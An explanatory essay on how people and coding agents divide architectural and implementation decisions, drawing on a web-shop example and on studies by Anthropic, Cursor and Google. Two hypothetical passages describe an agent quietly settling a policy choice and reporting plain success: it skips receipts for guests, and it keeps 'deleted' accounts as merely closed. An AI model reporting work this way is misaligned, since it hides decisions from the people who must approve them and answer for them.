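# How people and AI divide decisions in software engineering, from architecture to implementation

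## How software is built, and what coding agents do

Software engineering is the work of designing, writing, testing and maintaining computer programs. Programmers write a program as text, in a language such as Python or TypeScript, and a modest commercial product can fill thousands of files. Every file involves choices, which range from the design of the whole system, such as which parts it has and how they exchange data, to single lines, such as what happens when a customer leaves the email field blank. Until recently, people made almost all of these choices themselves or reused code in which other people had made them. Since 2025, coding agents have made more and more of them. A coding agent is an AI system that reads a project's code, edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until it judges the task done.

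### One feature, from request to release

The owner of a web shop might ask the developers to email customers a receipt when they buy something. The process of turning that request into a working feature is called the software development life cycle, which Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, describes as the path from planning through coding, testing and release.

Like nearly all instructions, the request is underspecified, meaning that it leaves many questions about the program's behavior open. Has a customer "bought" something when they press the button, or when the bank confirms the payment? Do people who check out without an account get a receipt? Does a refund trigger a second email? The finished program will behave in some way in each of these cases, even if it does nothing, so building it settles these questions whether or not anyone discusses them.

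Next the developers work out where the feature belongs in the codebase, which is all the files that make up the program. The shop's codebase is built on a framework, a ready-made skeleton for web programs that sets the general layout and calls the shop's own code at the right moments. It also uses libraries, which are packages of existing code that the shop's code calls for tasks such as formatting dates. The shop keeps its order and customer records in a database, a separate program that stores records and answers queries about them.

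The checkout page could email the receipt itself. This is simple, but if the mail service is down, a customer who has just paid is left looking at a frozen screen. The page could instead put a message in a queue for a second program to handle, which keeps the page fast but gives the team another program to run and monitor. The team also has to decide whether the shop saves a copy of every receipt or rebuilds a receipt from the order whenever someone asks for it. If the order record only points to the product, and the product's price goes up in March, a rebuilt receipt for a February purchase will show the wrong amount. Other code soon comes to rely on choices like these, which engineers call architectural decisions.

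Then somebody writes the code, which involves many more decisions, though smaller ones. These implementation decisions include what to name things, whether to print "€40" or "40.00 EUR", and how many times to retry when sending fails. Most are easy to change, but some are less harmless than they look. For example, if the program retries after the mail service has already accepted the first attempt, the customer gets two receipts.

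A test is a short program that runs a piece of the code and compares the result with what the test's author expected. A test for receipts might place a €40 order and check that exactly one email goes to the right address with the right total. Choosing which tests to write means deciding which behaviour matters. If nobody writes a test for refunds, the tests can pass even if the code handles them wrongly.

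All this happens on a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main version of the code unchanged. The developer then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main version. On GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, the pull request page shows the description, the discussion, the results of automatic checks and every changed line (GitHub, *About pull requests*). The automatic checking is called continuous integration, and it builds and tests a change before the project accepts it (Kumari, *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*). Typical steps include searching for leftover "to-do" notes, tidying the layout and testing how the new code works with connected services (Tom's Hardware, *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*).

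The human part is code review, in which a colleague reads the change and approves it or sends it back. Nothing in the changed code points to the missing refund email, so a reviewer will only catch the omission by remembering to ask about it. After approval, the developer merges the change and the team releases it, either to every customer at once or to a small group first while someone watches for bounced messages.

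*Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* (Morris, 2026), by a technologist at the consultancy Thoughtworks, groups these steps into two loops. In the "why loop", people turn ideas into working software and revise the ideas, while the "how loop" builds the software. The how loop contains three smaller ones: an outer loop for a whole feature, a middle loop for "stories" (slices of a feature small enough to build in one go), and an inner loop for code and tests. Deciding whether customers want receipts at all is part of the why loop, while setting the number of retries is part of the inner loop. A team can hand over work at any of these levels, and the level greatly affects which decisions people still make. A developer who hands over only the inner loop still chooses between the queue and the frozen screen, but one who hands over the whole feature may never learn that there was a choice.

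### The agent's working loop

A coding agent consists of a language model, which takes in text and produces text, and a harness, the software and rules that supply the model with context, limit it and check its output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The harness first assembles the prompt, the full text that goes to the model, and the developer who types the request writes only part of it. The request comes at the end. Before it, Codex places a description of which folders the agent may change and when it must ask permission, then standing instructions from several sources, then a note of which folder the agent is working in. Many projects keep such standing instructions in a file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, warns that if the agent follows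 a rule the user never wrote, such as adding a credit line for itself to a change, the rule may have come from text that the product inserted.

The model then returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to open a file or run a command. The harness runs any requested tool, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. One user request can set off hundreds of these rounds. They stop when the model returns a message with no tool request, which may be a report of finished work or a question, and control goes back to the user.

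To add the receipts, the agent could start by searching the codebase and opening the checkout code. It finds that the shop already sends password-reset emails through a certain library and drafts a plan to reuse it. It edits the checkout code, adds a template for the email, writes a test and runs all the tests. One older test now fails because its order belongs to a guest with no email address. The agent adds a condition that skips orders without an address, reruns the tests and sees them all pass. It reports that receipts now go out after checkout. Anthropic describes the same cycle in Claude Code as gathering context, taking action and verifying results, with phases that blend together.

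The repair in that run is ordinary programming, but it also sets a policy that some paying customers get no receipt. The owner might have preferred to require the address. The owner will find out only if the final report mentions the condition or someone reads the code.

A model can take in only so much text at once, a limit called the context window. When a long conversation approaches this limit, both Codex and Claude Code replace the earlier exchange with a condensed version. Anthropic cautions that detailed instructions from early in a conversation can get lost this way and advises users to put lasting rules in the instruction file. For example, if a developer says at the start that guests must always get receipts, the agent could lose that requirement later even though no one withdrew it.

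People can step in before, during and after a coding agent's work. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the code and proposes an approach before editing any source files, when design choices such as whether to use a queue are easiest to change. During the work, a person can stop the agent with a key press or type a correction that it picks up before its next step. People can also control individual steps through action approval. In manual mode, Claude Code requires approval before each file edit and command. In auto mode, a classifier, a program that sorts actions by risk, reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones. Recent versions start terminal sessions in auto mode by default. Afterwards, the person can read the result or undo it, since the harness saves a copy of each file before the agent edits it. Undo doesn't reverse effects on outside systems, such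 as receipts emailed to real customers by mistake.

Action approval and code review check different things. When developers approve an action, they judge whether that step is safe to take. A developer could approve forty safe commands in a row without seeing the decision about guests.

Morris classifies people by their position relative to the how loop. People outside the loop describe the outcome they want and leave the rest to the agent, a style widely known as vibe coding. People in the loop inspect the code as the agent produces it, and people "on the loop" work on the harness. If the receipts show the wrong tax, a developer in the loop corrects the template or tells the agent to, while a developer on the loop adds a test or a rule so that the agent gets tax right from then on. Morris favours working on the loop, largely because agents produce code faster than people can read it.

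The loop can also take over work that developers used to do outside it. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* starts with a developer who asks for a like button, checks the result by hand and writes the next prompt. The developer can first hand over the checking by writing instructions to open the page, click the button and look for errors. The developer can then hand over the decision about when to stop, using a second model that sends the agent back to work until it meets a stated goal or runs out of attempts. Next, a timer can start the run, and finally the developer can hand over the prompt itself. In Anthropic's example, an hourly routine collects bug reports from a chat channel and has agents fix them, without a person asking for any particular fix.

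### From single lines to teams of agents

The amount of work that people hand to AI at once has grown quickly. GitHub's Copilot, previewed in 2021 and opened to all developers in 2022, suggested the next line or function, and the developer accepted the suggestion or kept typing. By 2024, editors such as Cursor could draft changes across several files from a plain-language description. A Microsoft essay on how people and agents work together describes this as the point where the developer's job moved from producing code to evaluating it. Claude Code followed in February 2025, announced in a single bullet point at the launch of a new model, as Willison (2026) recalls in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. *Agentic Much?* (2026), an academic study of agents on GitHub, says that coding agents emerged as a category in the first half of 2025 and notes that they could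 produce a complete pull request from a description of the task.

Teams of agents came next. In February 2026, Osmani's *Claude Code Swarms* reported that a lead agent in Claude Code could now delegate to others working in parallel, though Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* still labels the feature experimental, and it is off by default. Delegation can run through several layers. In an example from Osmani's *The Code Agent Orchestra*, a top-level agent passes the brief "Build the search feature" to a second agent, which splits it among specialists, and the first never sees the details. The older ways of working remain in use. Microsoft presents its patterns as options to choose from, depending on how clearly someone can define the work and check the result.

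Agents started more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to company data reported by Tom's Hardware. JetBrains Research's *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), which surveyed over 15,000 professional developers between May and July, found that an average of about 47% of their code was written entirely by agents. This figure is rough, since developers estimated the shares for their previous month in broad bands, and the averages for agent-written, AI-assisted and manual code add up to 112%. The shares also varied widely, and only about 22% of developers had agents write more than four-fifths of their code.

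Both figures measure output, which is a poor guide to who made the decisions. The agents' share rises by the same amount whether a developer specified the queue, the stored copies and the rule for guests before having an agent write the code, or pasted in the owner's sentence and merged whatever the agent returned.

Habits around these tools also change faster than people notice. Two members of the Claude Code team told Willison in July 2026 how theirs had changed. Cat Wu remembered carefully reading every permission prompt when the product was new, and often refusing. Thariq Shihipar had also read the prompts at first, but could no longer remember pressing "yes". Shihipar said it now felt as though auto mode had always been there, and called this "amnesia". Their accounts don't suggest that the change was a mistake, but they raise two questions central to this subject: who makes which decisions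 when people and agents build software together, and whether anyone notices when that changes.

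## What makes a decision architectural

An architectural decision, at the macro end of the scale, shapes a system as a whole and is hard to change later, while an implementation decision, at the micro end, affects only a small part of the code and is easy to change later. Decisions usually become harder to reverse over time because other things come to depend on them. A developer can replace the format of the web shop's order numbers in a minute on the day they pick it, but a year later the old format is in thousands of customers' emails and in the courier's software.

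Decisions that affect more of the code are usually harder to change, but there are exceptions. Reindenting every file touches the whole codebase, yet a formatting tool does it in seconds. The function that scrambles customers' passwords before storage may be ten lines long, but replacing it can take months. Scrambling can't be reversed, so teams usually wait for each customer to log in again and then store the password the new way. When a decision affects a lot of code but is easy to change, or the reverse, the effort of changing it is the better guide to how carefully someone should choose, because the team will have to do that work if the choice is bad.

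Programmers also use "macro" and "micro" in a narrower sense for systems built from microservices, small programs that separate teams can develop and release on their own. In Educative's online course lesson *Architecture Decisions*, macro decisions are those every service must share, such as how services communicate and how they check a user's identity. Each team can make micro decisions alone. The choice of database for one service could be micro in this sense even if the database is hard to replace.

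### Where the definitions disagree

Fred Brooks managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers and their operating system in the 1960s. In *Aristocracy, Democracy, and System Design*, a chapter of *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he defined architecture as the complete specification of the user interface, meaning everything in the manuals that a user would need. In an example he took from his colleague Gerrit Blaauw, a clock's architecture is its face, hands and winding knob, and a child who has learned to read a wristwatch can also read the clock on a church tower. The implementation is the mechanism inside the case. A third phase, realization, is the physical construction, which for a computer involves things such as cables and power supplies.

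Brooks wanted very few people to do the architecture, because a system is easier to use when it follows one set of ideas. He learned this from a mistake on the operating system. The architecture manager had ten people and wanted ten months to write the specifications, three more than the schedule allowed, so Brooks gave the job to the 150 implementers instead. They still finished three months late, with worse results, and Brooks estimated that the lack of unity added a year of debugging.

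Brooks put module boundaries (how the code divides into parts) and table structures on the implementer's side of this line, though many engineers today would call both architecture.

*Who Needs an Architect?* (Fowler, 2003) quotes at length the computer scientist Ralph Johnson, who doubted that anyone could objectively separate architectural decisions from other decisions. Johnson had reviewed an engineering standard that defined architecture as the highest-level concept of a system, made up of its significant components. Johnson objected that customers and developers have different high-level concepts, and that a component is significant only because the expert developers say so. Johnson also disliked defining architecture as the decisions a project must make early, arguing that these are the decisions people *wish* they could get right early, but are no more likely to get right than any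 others. Johnson preferred to call architecture the expert developers' shared understanding of the design, or simply "the important stuff". Developers of business software might mention their Oracle database in the first sentence about their system, while developers of a medical imaging program might ignore the same database because their difficulties lie in analysing the images.

Martin Fowler then explained that people want to get some things right early because they perceive them as hard to change. Grady Booch makes difficulty of change the only test in *Handbook of Software Architecture*, which defines architecture as the significant design decisions, "where significant is measured by the cost of change". He adds that every software system has an architecture, though most emerge without anyone intending them. *Essays on Software Architecture* instead identifies non-architectural decisions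 as those the architecture leaves to the judgement of later designers and implementers. That describes how teams delegate, but it is a poor test, because handing the order-number format to a junior developer doesn't make it easier to change.

*Hidden or Formal Architects* (Borowa, Nowak and Nowak, 2026) traces the idea of architecture as a set of decisions, rather than components, to a 2005 paper by Jansen and Bosch. The change matters because some decisions leave no trace in the code. *One Size Fits All?* (2026), a comparison of templates for recording decisions, lists four kinds from the work of Philippe Kruchten. Existence decisions add something to the system, ban decisions keep something out, property decisions set rules for the whole system, and executive decisions concern process, resources or business constraints. If a team bans a library because of its licence, for example, a diagram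 of the finished system won't show that decision.

Eden and Kazman give a more exact criterion in *Architecture, Design, Implementation* (2003). They call a statement about a program local if, once true, it stays true however the program grows. "The order page uses this price formatter" is local, because adding other code doesn't make it false. "Every class inherits from one common ancestor" is non-local, because a single new class can break it. Architectural statements are the non-local ones. In a talk to a standards group, Eden (2024) described them as statements that a program can violate by growing. A second criterion separates design from implementation. A design, such as a general pattern for creating objects, can have infinitely many instances, whereas a program's code describes just one structure.

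These definitions classify some ordinary decisions differently. A rule that all function names must be in English is architectural for Eden and Kazman, since any new function can break it, but not for Booch, since renaming takes little work. The layout of the shop's order table is implementation for Brooks, but for Booch it becomes architecture as orders accumulate and the layout gets harder to change. Johnson defines architecture as what the experts agree is important, which excludes a choice that nobody noticed. Booch's definition can include such a choice because it depends on how hard the decision is to change. That makes it more useful for working out who decided what, including when no one did.

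### Three distinctions that look similar

Brooks distinguishes *what* a program does from *how* it does it, and either kind of decision can be macro or micro. The subject line of an emailed receipt is part of what the customer gets, but anyone can change it in a minute. The type of number in a database column is part of how the shop's software works, and changing it can take years. Anthropic's study of Claude Code users separates planning decisions from execution decisions, which is closer to Brooks's distinction than to the one between macro and micro.

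We can't tell whether a decision is architectural by asking whether it is about business or technology. Raising the minimum order for free delivery from €50 to €60 is a business decision that changes one number. Selling only in euros is also a business decision, but if the developers respond by storing every price as a number without a currency, adding a second currency later will mean revisiting every calculation that involves money. Kruchten's executive decisions are on the list of architectural decisions because a constraint from outside the code can shape all of it.

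The amount of code involved in a decision is a misleading guide to whether it is architectural. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary toy shop that gives each toy a 32-bit number, which can go no higher than 2,147,483,647. To get more numbers, a developer changes one word in the definition of a toy, from "int32" to "int64". But every piece of code that handles the number may need to change too, and some of those places are hard to spot. One line checks whether a toy is new by shifting its number 31 places to read the first bit. After the edit, the line has to shift the number 63 places, but the compiler, the tool that turns the code into a runnable program, gives no warning. Google's developers took around two years to make this kind of change by hand for one real identifier. In contrast, a developer can easily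 delete a 3,000-line page of sales charts that nothing else uses.

Counting the components a change affects works better than counting lines, but it doesn't show whether the change alters the system's structure. *Result of Early Design Decisions*, a set of lecture slides hosted by Clemson University, divides changes into local ones (a single component), non-local ones (several components) and architectural ones, which alter the overall layout of the system or how its parts communicate. Google's two-year change would count as non-local rather than architectural, because the parts stayed where they were.

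### Four hard cases

Johnson used the programming language as a test case. For most projects, the language is part of the architecture if architecture means the early decisions, but not if it means the arrangement of components. If it means the decisions that are hard to change, the answer depends on how much code there is and who has to translate it. Brooks's definition excludes the language, because users don't see what language a program is written in. The exception is a compiler, whose architecture is the manual for the language it translates.

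Suppose the address of each customer's page ends in a customer number. Sequential numbers are short and easy to read out over the phone, but they let a competitor open one account in January and another in February, subtract, and learn how many customers joined in between. Worse, if a developer forgets to check who is requesting a page, a stranger can go through every customer's page by adding one to the number each time. Random identifiers don't reveal how many customers joined, and they make it impractical to find pages by guessing. The choice may affect only one line of code, but if the shop changes the format after emailing links to customers, it has to keep the old links working or break them. Brooks would call this decision architectural because customers see the links, and Booch would because changing it later is expensive.

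A database that stores times without a time zone can contain ambiguous entries. In Paris, for example, "25 October 2026, 02:30" happens twice, because the clocks go back that night. This may cause no trouble while a shop and its customers are all in one country. When the shop expands abroad, somebody has to work out what every old entry meant, and for some entries that is no longer possible. Leaving out the time zone is a detail of table structure under Brooks's definition, but judged by how hard it is to change, it is among the shop's most architectural choices, because no amount of work can fully reverse it.

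A retry rule for failed payments, such as "try three times", contains two decisions. One is the number of attempts, which is a setting. The other is how the bank will recognise a second attempt as the same payment, which requires every attempt to carry a shared reference. Without that reference, a retry can charge a customer twice. The rule that no order is ever charged twice is also non-local in Eden and Kazman's sense, because a new subscription feature could break it without touching the checkout code.

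The cost-of-change definition covers the work of reversing a decision but not the harm done before anyone reverses it, so a micro decision can still be dangerous. If the retry rule is wrong, a developer can correct it in a minute, but by then it may have charged hundreds of people twice.

### What a check is worth

Some invented figures show how to compare two decisions of the same size. Say a function name has a 30% chance of being wrong and takes 0.1 hour to fix, while an identifier format has only a 10% chance of being wrong but takes 200 hours to fix once the shop is running. The expected cost of each decision is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the time needed to fix it:

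- function name: 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.03 hour
- identifier format: 0.10 × 200 = 20 hours

If a human check takes 0.25 hour, checking the name takes about eight times as long as it could save, while checking the format takes an eightieth of the time it could save. Each decision is a single line of code, and the format is worth checking even though it is less likely to be wrong. Some architects call this combination of uncertainty and effort to change a decision's criticality.

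The arithmetic assumes that a check always finds the mistake, but a reviewer who caught only one bad identifier format in eighty would still break even. A bigger difficulty is that somebody has to recognise which line is worth a quarter of an hour of checking, and in a pull request the identifier line looks much like the lines around it.

The correction takes 200 hours after launch but might take ten minutes before it, so a check is worth doing only if it comes early enough.

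### Does cheap rewriting shrink architecture?

If decisions are architectural because they are hard to change, then anything that makes them easier to change takes them out of the architecture. This happened well before coding agents. Developers of business software commonly believed that they had to get the database layout right early, until Martin Fowler's colleague Pramod Sadalage devised a way to change the layout and move the data easily. Fowler concluded that the layout on that project was no longer architectural. He thinks an architect's job includes getting rid of architecture by making decisions reversible. Johnson cautioned that developers can make any one aspect of a program easy to change, but making everything easy to change makes the whole program very complex.

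With coding agents, the argument applies to almost all code. Chad Fowler, a different Fowler, argues in The Phoenix Architecture's *Most of Your Architecture Was Just Expensive Code* (2026) that people long confused two kinds of difficulty. Some decisions are hard to change because much of the system's meaning depends on them. Others were hard to change only because rewriting code was expensive. A company might keep a web framework for a decade because replacing it meant rewriting millions of lines. To tell the two apart, Chad Fowler suggests imagining that agents regenerate the whole system tomorrow with one thing different, and asking whether anyone would care. Few people would care about a new framework, but they would care if the payments code could now edit the company's ledger, or if customer data could leave the region it was supposed to stay in.

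Chad Fowler doesn't conclude that architecture matters less, because the difficulty of changing systems also used to protect them. Nobody casually altered a permissions scheme when doing so took six months. An agent can now remove such a boundary in seconds, with every test still passing. If difficulty of change meant only the work of editing code, the boundary would stop being architectural just as it became easy to remove. The definition has to include everything that depends on the decision, much of which is outside the codebase.

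Google's code migrations give some idea of how much AI reduces the total effort of changing software. Ziftci and colleagues report that three developers carried out 39 migrations from 32-bit to 64-bit identifiers over twelve months. A language model generated about 69% of the 93,574 edits, and the developers estimated that the total time fell by half compared with earlier migrations by hand. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) describes the same kind of work in Google's advertising business, where doing all of it by hand would have taken hundreds of engineer-years. It also reports savings of about half, with a greater speed-up on the code changes alone. The rest of the job included finding the code to change, reviewing the changes and releasing them carefully to users.

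Both papers describe models from 2024 or earlier. Today's agents would surely do more of the editing, and probably more of the searching and checking. But even if they halved the identifier repair in the invented example, it would still take 100 hours, and the expected repair time would be 10 hours. A quarter-hour check would stop being worthwhile only if the repair fell to 2.5 hours, an eightieth of the original.

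Some decisions are also hard to change for reasons that have little to do with writing code. An agent can rewrite every line that handles times, but it can't recover a time zone that nobody recorded. It can change the format in which the shop sends orders to the courier, but the courier company has to agree to the change and schedule the work on its own software. Agents at the courier might speed up that work, but people at both companies would still have to agree on a date. Habits take even longer to change. If warehouse staff have learned to recognise urgent orders by the first digit of the order number, a new number format means retraining them, and the developers may not know about the habit until parcels start going out late.

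Rebecca Wirfs-Brock (2011), in *Agile Architecture Myths #4*, borrows an analogy for this from Stewart Brand's book on how buildings change. A building has layers, from the site and the structure to the furniture, and some are much harder to change than others. AI has made the code inside a single program far quicker to change, but it has helped much less with changing stored data and promises to outsiders. So the objection is right about frameworks and, increasingly, programming languages. It is mostly wrong about identifiers in public links and times recorded without a time zone, because typing the code was never the main reason those were hard to change.

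### Who made these decisions among people

Job titles are a poor guide to who makes architectural decisions. Borowa and colleagues surveyed 54 practitioners from different companies and interviewed seven of them. Only 16 of the 54 had a formal architect on their team, but 21 said that an architect frequently or always took part in architectural decisions. The researchers infer that some teams have informal architects, whom teammates treat as architects even though they don't have the title. Senior developers, specialists and technical leads had the most influence, and teams often discussed a decision together before one experienced person had the final say.

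Less experienced developers also made architectural decisions. Among those with one to three years' experience, 30% said they did so frequently or always, and 26% said they never did. Among those with four to ten years, nearly 40% said they did so frequently or always. The most senior respondents made these decisions slightly less often than this middle group, and one interviewee explained that senior people often delegate them. Clients and upper management usually didn't take part, though a few respondents said these groups always did.

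The sample was small and mostly European, and its 54 people were split by experience, so each percentage rests on few answers. Recruitment also affects the result a great deal. Borowa and colleagues found respondents at university career fairs and on social media, whereas an earlier survey recruited from software-architecture communities, and only 5 of its 101 participants had no architect on their projects. Large teams may differ, since every respondent in a team of more than 20 thought a formal architect was necessary.

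The researchers also showed respondents a list of example decisions before asking who made them, because people disagree about what counts as architectural. A developer who chooses an identifier format may not consider the choice architectural, and a team without an architect may have nobody responsible for pointing out that it is.

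## Who makes which decisions today

Making a decision involves pointing out that there is a choice, coming up with options, picking one, approving the result and answering for it if it goes wrong. A developer working alone does all of this without separating the parts. When people work with coding agents, different parties often do different parts, so the question of who decided something can have several correct answers.

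Suppose the owner of the web shop asks for a button for customers to delete their accounts. Past orders point to the customer's record, which complicates deletion. The program could erase the record and leave the orders pointing to a missing record, blank out the name and address, or mark the account as closed and keep everything. The agent might find the problem while reading the code and list these options. The developer then picks one, a colleague approves the pull request, and the shop is accountable to any customer who expected their data to be erased.

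In the same job, the agent could instead mark accounts as closed instead of deleting them, write the code and report that the button works. The colleague would still approve the change and the shop would still be responsible for it, but the agent would have noticed that there was a choice and made it. Nobody at the shop may know that the records of customers who pressed "delete" are still in the database.

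Researchers who study how people work with machines have made similar divisions for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risks of a company's own agents, traces them to a ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens separated four kinds of work that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each to a different degree. A coding agent in plan mode, for example, does nearly all the gathering and analysis, then proposes an action and waits for approval.

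*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) defines five levels of agent autonomy, each named after the user's role. An operator directs the agent. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over at any point. A consultant provides expertise and preferences while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it fails, reaches a risky step or needs permission, and an observer can read the logs and press an off switch. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes the operator as in charge of long-term planning, but says that by the consultant level the agent takes the initiative in planning too. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless approvals" as an open problem for approvers, which fits the colleague who approved the delete button without knowing what it did.

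A developer rarely keeps one role for a whole session. They can dictate the database layout, as an operator would, and an hour later merge a retry rule without looking at it. Measuring who decides therefore requires looking at individual decisions.

### Anthropic's count of decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates who made which decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the person wrote about four prompts, and Claude worked for a while after each.

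A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session. It classified each one as planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) or execution (which files to change, what code to write, which language to use, which commands to run), and attributed it to either the person or Claude. This gave each session two figures, the person's share of planning decisions and their share of execution decisions.

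On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Anthropic concludes that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it.

Anthropic also found that Claude took an average of around 10 actions after each prompt. The average was about 8 when the person made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. About 2% of sessions averaged more than 100 actions per prompt.

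A long run of actions may follow a prompt that leaves nearly everything open or one that settles many questions in advance, so it is not necessarily a sign that the person has handed over the decisions. In typical novice sessions, each prompt set off about 5 actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions. Claude rated each person's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they framed their directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and who tended to correct whom. The rating did not depend on job title. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert by knowing exactly which accounting rules a Python script had to enforce.

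Experts also succeeded more often. A session counted as a "verified success" if the model judged that the person had achieved their goal and the session contained at least one concrete sign of it, such as passing tests or saved work. Novice sessions met this standard 15% of the time, and sessions rated intermediate or higher met it 28–33% of the time. Novice sessions were at least partially successful 77% of the time, compared with 91–92% for the higher-rated sessions. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad occupation, so the gap doesn't simply come from experts choosing different tasks.

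The difference was clearest in sessions that ran into trouble. Novices gave up on 19% of these sessions without any code written, compared with 5–7% for the other groups. Experts turned 15% of their troubled sessions into verified successes, compared with 4% for novices, even though the experts' tasks in these sessions tended to be more valuable and were probably harder.

Working in software made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

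The link between expertise and success calls for caution, partly because both were judged from the same conversation. Someone who gives exact instructions and then writes "yes, that's what I wanted" may be rated as more expert, and the confirmation also counts as evidence of success. Anthropic raises a similar concern about managers. They had the highest verified success of any large occupation group, possibly because they are more likely to say when they have got what they asked for.

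The mix of work changed during those seven months. Fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%, while operating software, which includes releasing and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. Writing documents and analysing data together roughly doubled to about 20%. A repair usually starts with an undisputed goal, while a new report or feature leaves more to plan, so the changing mix could shift the 70% and 20% averages even if people handle each kind of task as they did before.

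### How architectural decisions end up with the agent

"People decide what, the agent decides how" sounds as if people keep the architecture. But Anthropic's categories ignore how hard a decision is to change. The choice of programming language counts as execution, for instance. Here is how some of the shop's decisions would probably be sorted:

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| **Architectural** | Whether customer data may leave the country | Whether customer numbers are sequential or random |
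| **Implementation** | Whether the delete button asks "Are you sure?" | What to call the function that deletes an account |

The agent makes about 80% of the decisions in the right-hand column, but this average doesn't show how many of the architectural ones the agent makes. In a session with 40 execution decisions, two of them architectural, a person who makes eight has made 20%, whichever eight they are. An experienced developer might make sure to include both architectural decisions, while someone who doesn't know that those two matter might decide only file names and page layout. If the person's eight were chosen at random, the agent would make both architectural decisions about 64% of the time.

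Averaging across sessions creates another problem, because a short session counts as much as a long one. In an invented example, a person makes all 4 planning decisions in one session and 16 of 40 in another. Their shares of 100% and 40% average to 70%, but they made only 20 of the 44 decisions, or about 45%. If people hand over more decisions in longer sessions, as in this example, their share of all planning decisions is below the 70% average.

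The classifier also had to assign each decision to one party. If Claude lists three ways to delete an account and the developer replies "the second", the developer has chosen, but Claude noticed the problem and decided which options to offer. Decisions are even harder to assign when a plan moves between sessions. If a developer has Claude write a plan on Monday and pastes it into a new session on Tuesday, the new session would show the developer supplying a complete plan, and the classifier could credit the developer with every decision in it.

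Decisions that nobody noticed are the hardest to count. If neither the developer nor Claude mentions what happens to old orders, for example, the classifier can list that decision only if it detects the omission itself. Claude usually wrote the code that settled such questions, so leaving them out probably makes people's share of the decisions look larger than it was.

Anthropic checked its classifier's labels for the kind of work against automatic records, and more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. This supports the labels for kinds of work, but a record of changed lines can't show whose idea a change was. Anthropic also reports that its classifiers agreed with a strong reference model on the majority of sessions, and cautions that sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as the standard. Agreement between models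 is weaker evidence than a match with automatic records, since two models can make the same mistake. A fair amount of mislabelling would not erase the gap between 70% and 20%, but it could account for a change of five points from one year to the next.

Finally, Anthropic left out automated use and use through other companies' editors, so the 70% describes only people who were talking to the agent. A company can, for example, build Claude Code into a program that runs every night with no person present. Anthropic says such non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity. Including it would probably lower the people's share of decisions, because people can make decisions only when they set the program up or look at its results.

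### An earlier reading from inside Anthropic

A year before the most recent evidence, Anthropic asked its own staff how they divide decisions with AI (*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, 2025). In August 2025 it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It also analysed 200,000 internal Claude Code sessions from February and August of that year.

Staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. They tended to hand over tasks that were self-contained, boring or easy to check. They kept design decisions that depended on taste or on knowing the organisation. One engineer's rule was to keep "the high-level thinking and design" and delegate whatever else they could.

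This rule appears to have been loosening already. In the usage records, code design and planning rose from 1% of Claude Code use in February to 10% in August, and building new features rose from 14% to 37%. Prompts per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Many interviewees called the boundary a "moving target". One compared the shift to using Google Maps at first only for unfamiliar routes, then for the last mile of familiar ones, and finally for the daily commute, trusting its detours.

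The rise to 10% reflects how often people used Claude for design, not how many design decisions it made. Someone who asks for three designs and rejects them all has still used Claude for design. But the agent was helping to generate and compare options, which can shape a choice even when a person makes it. Lalit Maganti, a developer Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, was free to reject every architecture AI suggested for a project, but he describes spending weeks on designs that "felt productive in the moment but collapsed under scrutiny".

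Anthropic's staff are unusual developers because they make the product and get early access to it. Their answers weren't anonymous, and the people who volunteered may have had stronger opinions than those who didn't. The usage figures are only shares, so design could have risen to 10% partly because people did less of something else with Claude.

The survey's 0–20% and the later study's 70% and 20% can't be read as a trend, because the survey asked how much work people could hand over with little or no checking, while the later study counted decisions. An engineer who checks every line may fully delegate nothing and still let Claude make most of the execution decisions before checking them.

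Developers now have much stronger models than Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which respondents to that survey had. Auto mode is now the default in terminal sessions, so people no longer approve most steps individually. The later study found that, among outside users, Claude was already making around 30% of planning decisions, the kind Anthropic's engineers had most wanted to keep for themselves.

### What other developers ask for

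Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago has studied developers who use Cursor. Cursor published summaries of two of these studies and was a partner in the second, so it has an interest in the results.

*The productivity impact of coding agents* (Schulz, 2025) reports that about 61% of the requests that opened a conversation in Cursor asked the agent to write code. The others asked it to explain something or make a plan. More experienced developers were slightly more likely to plan first. The difference was 1.6 percentage points for each standard deviation of experience, according to *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, an RDEL newsletter article on the study. An opening request for code doesn't show whether the developer had already worked out the design.

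Companies using Cursor merged 39% more pull requests after its agent became the default, compared with companies that weren't using Cursor. The average pull request didn't change significantly in size, so reviewers at the companies using Cursor had more code to approve.

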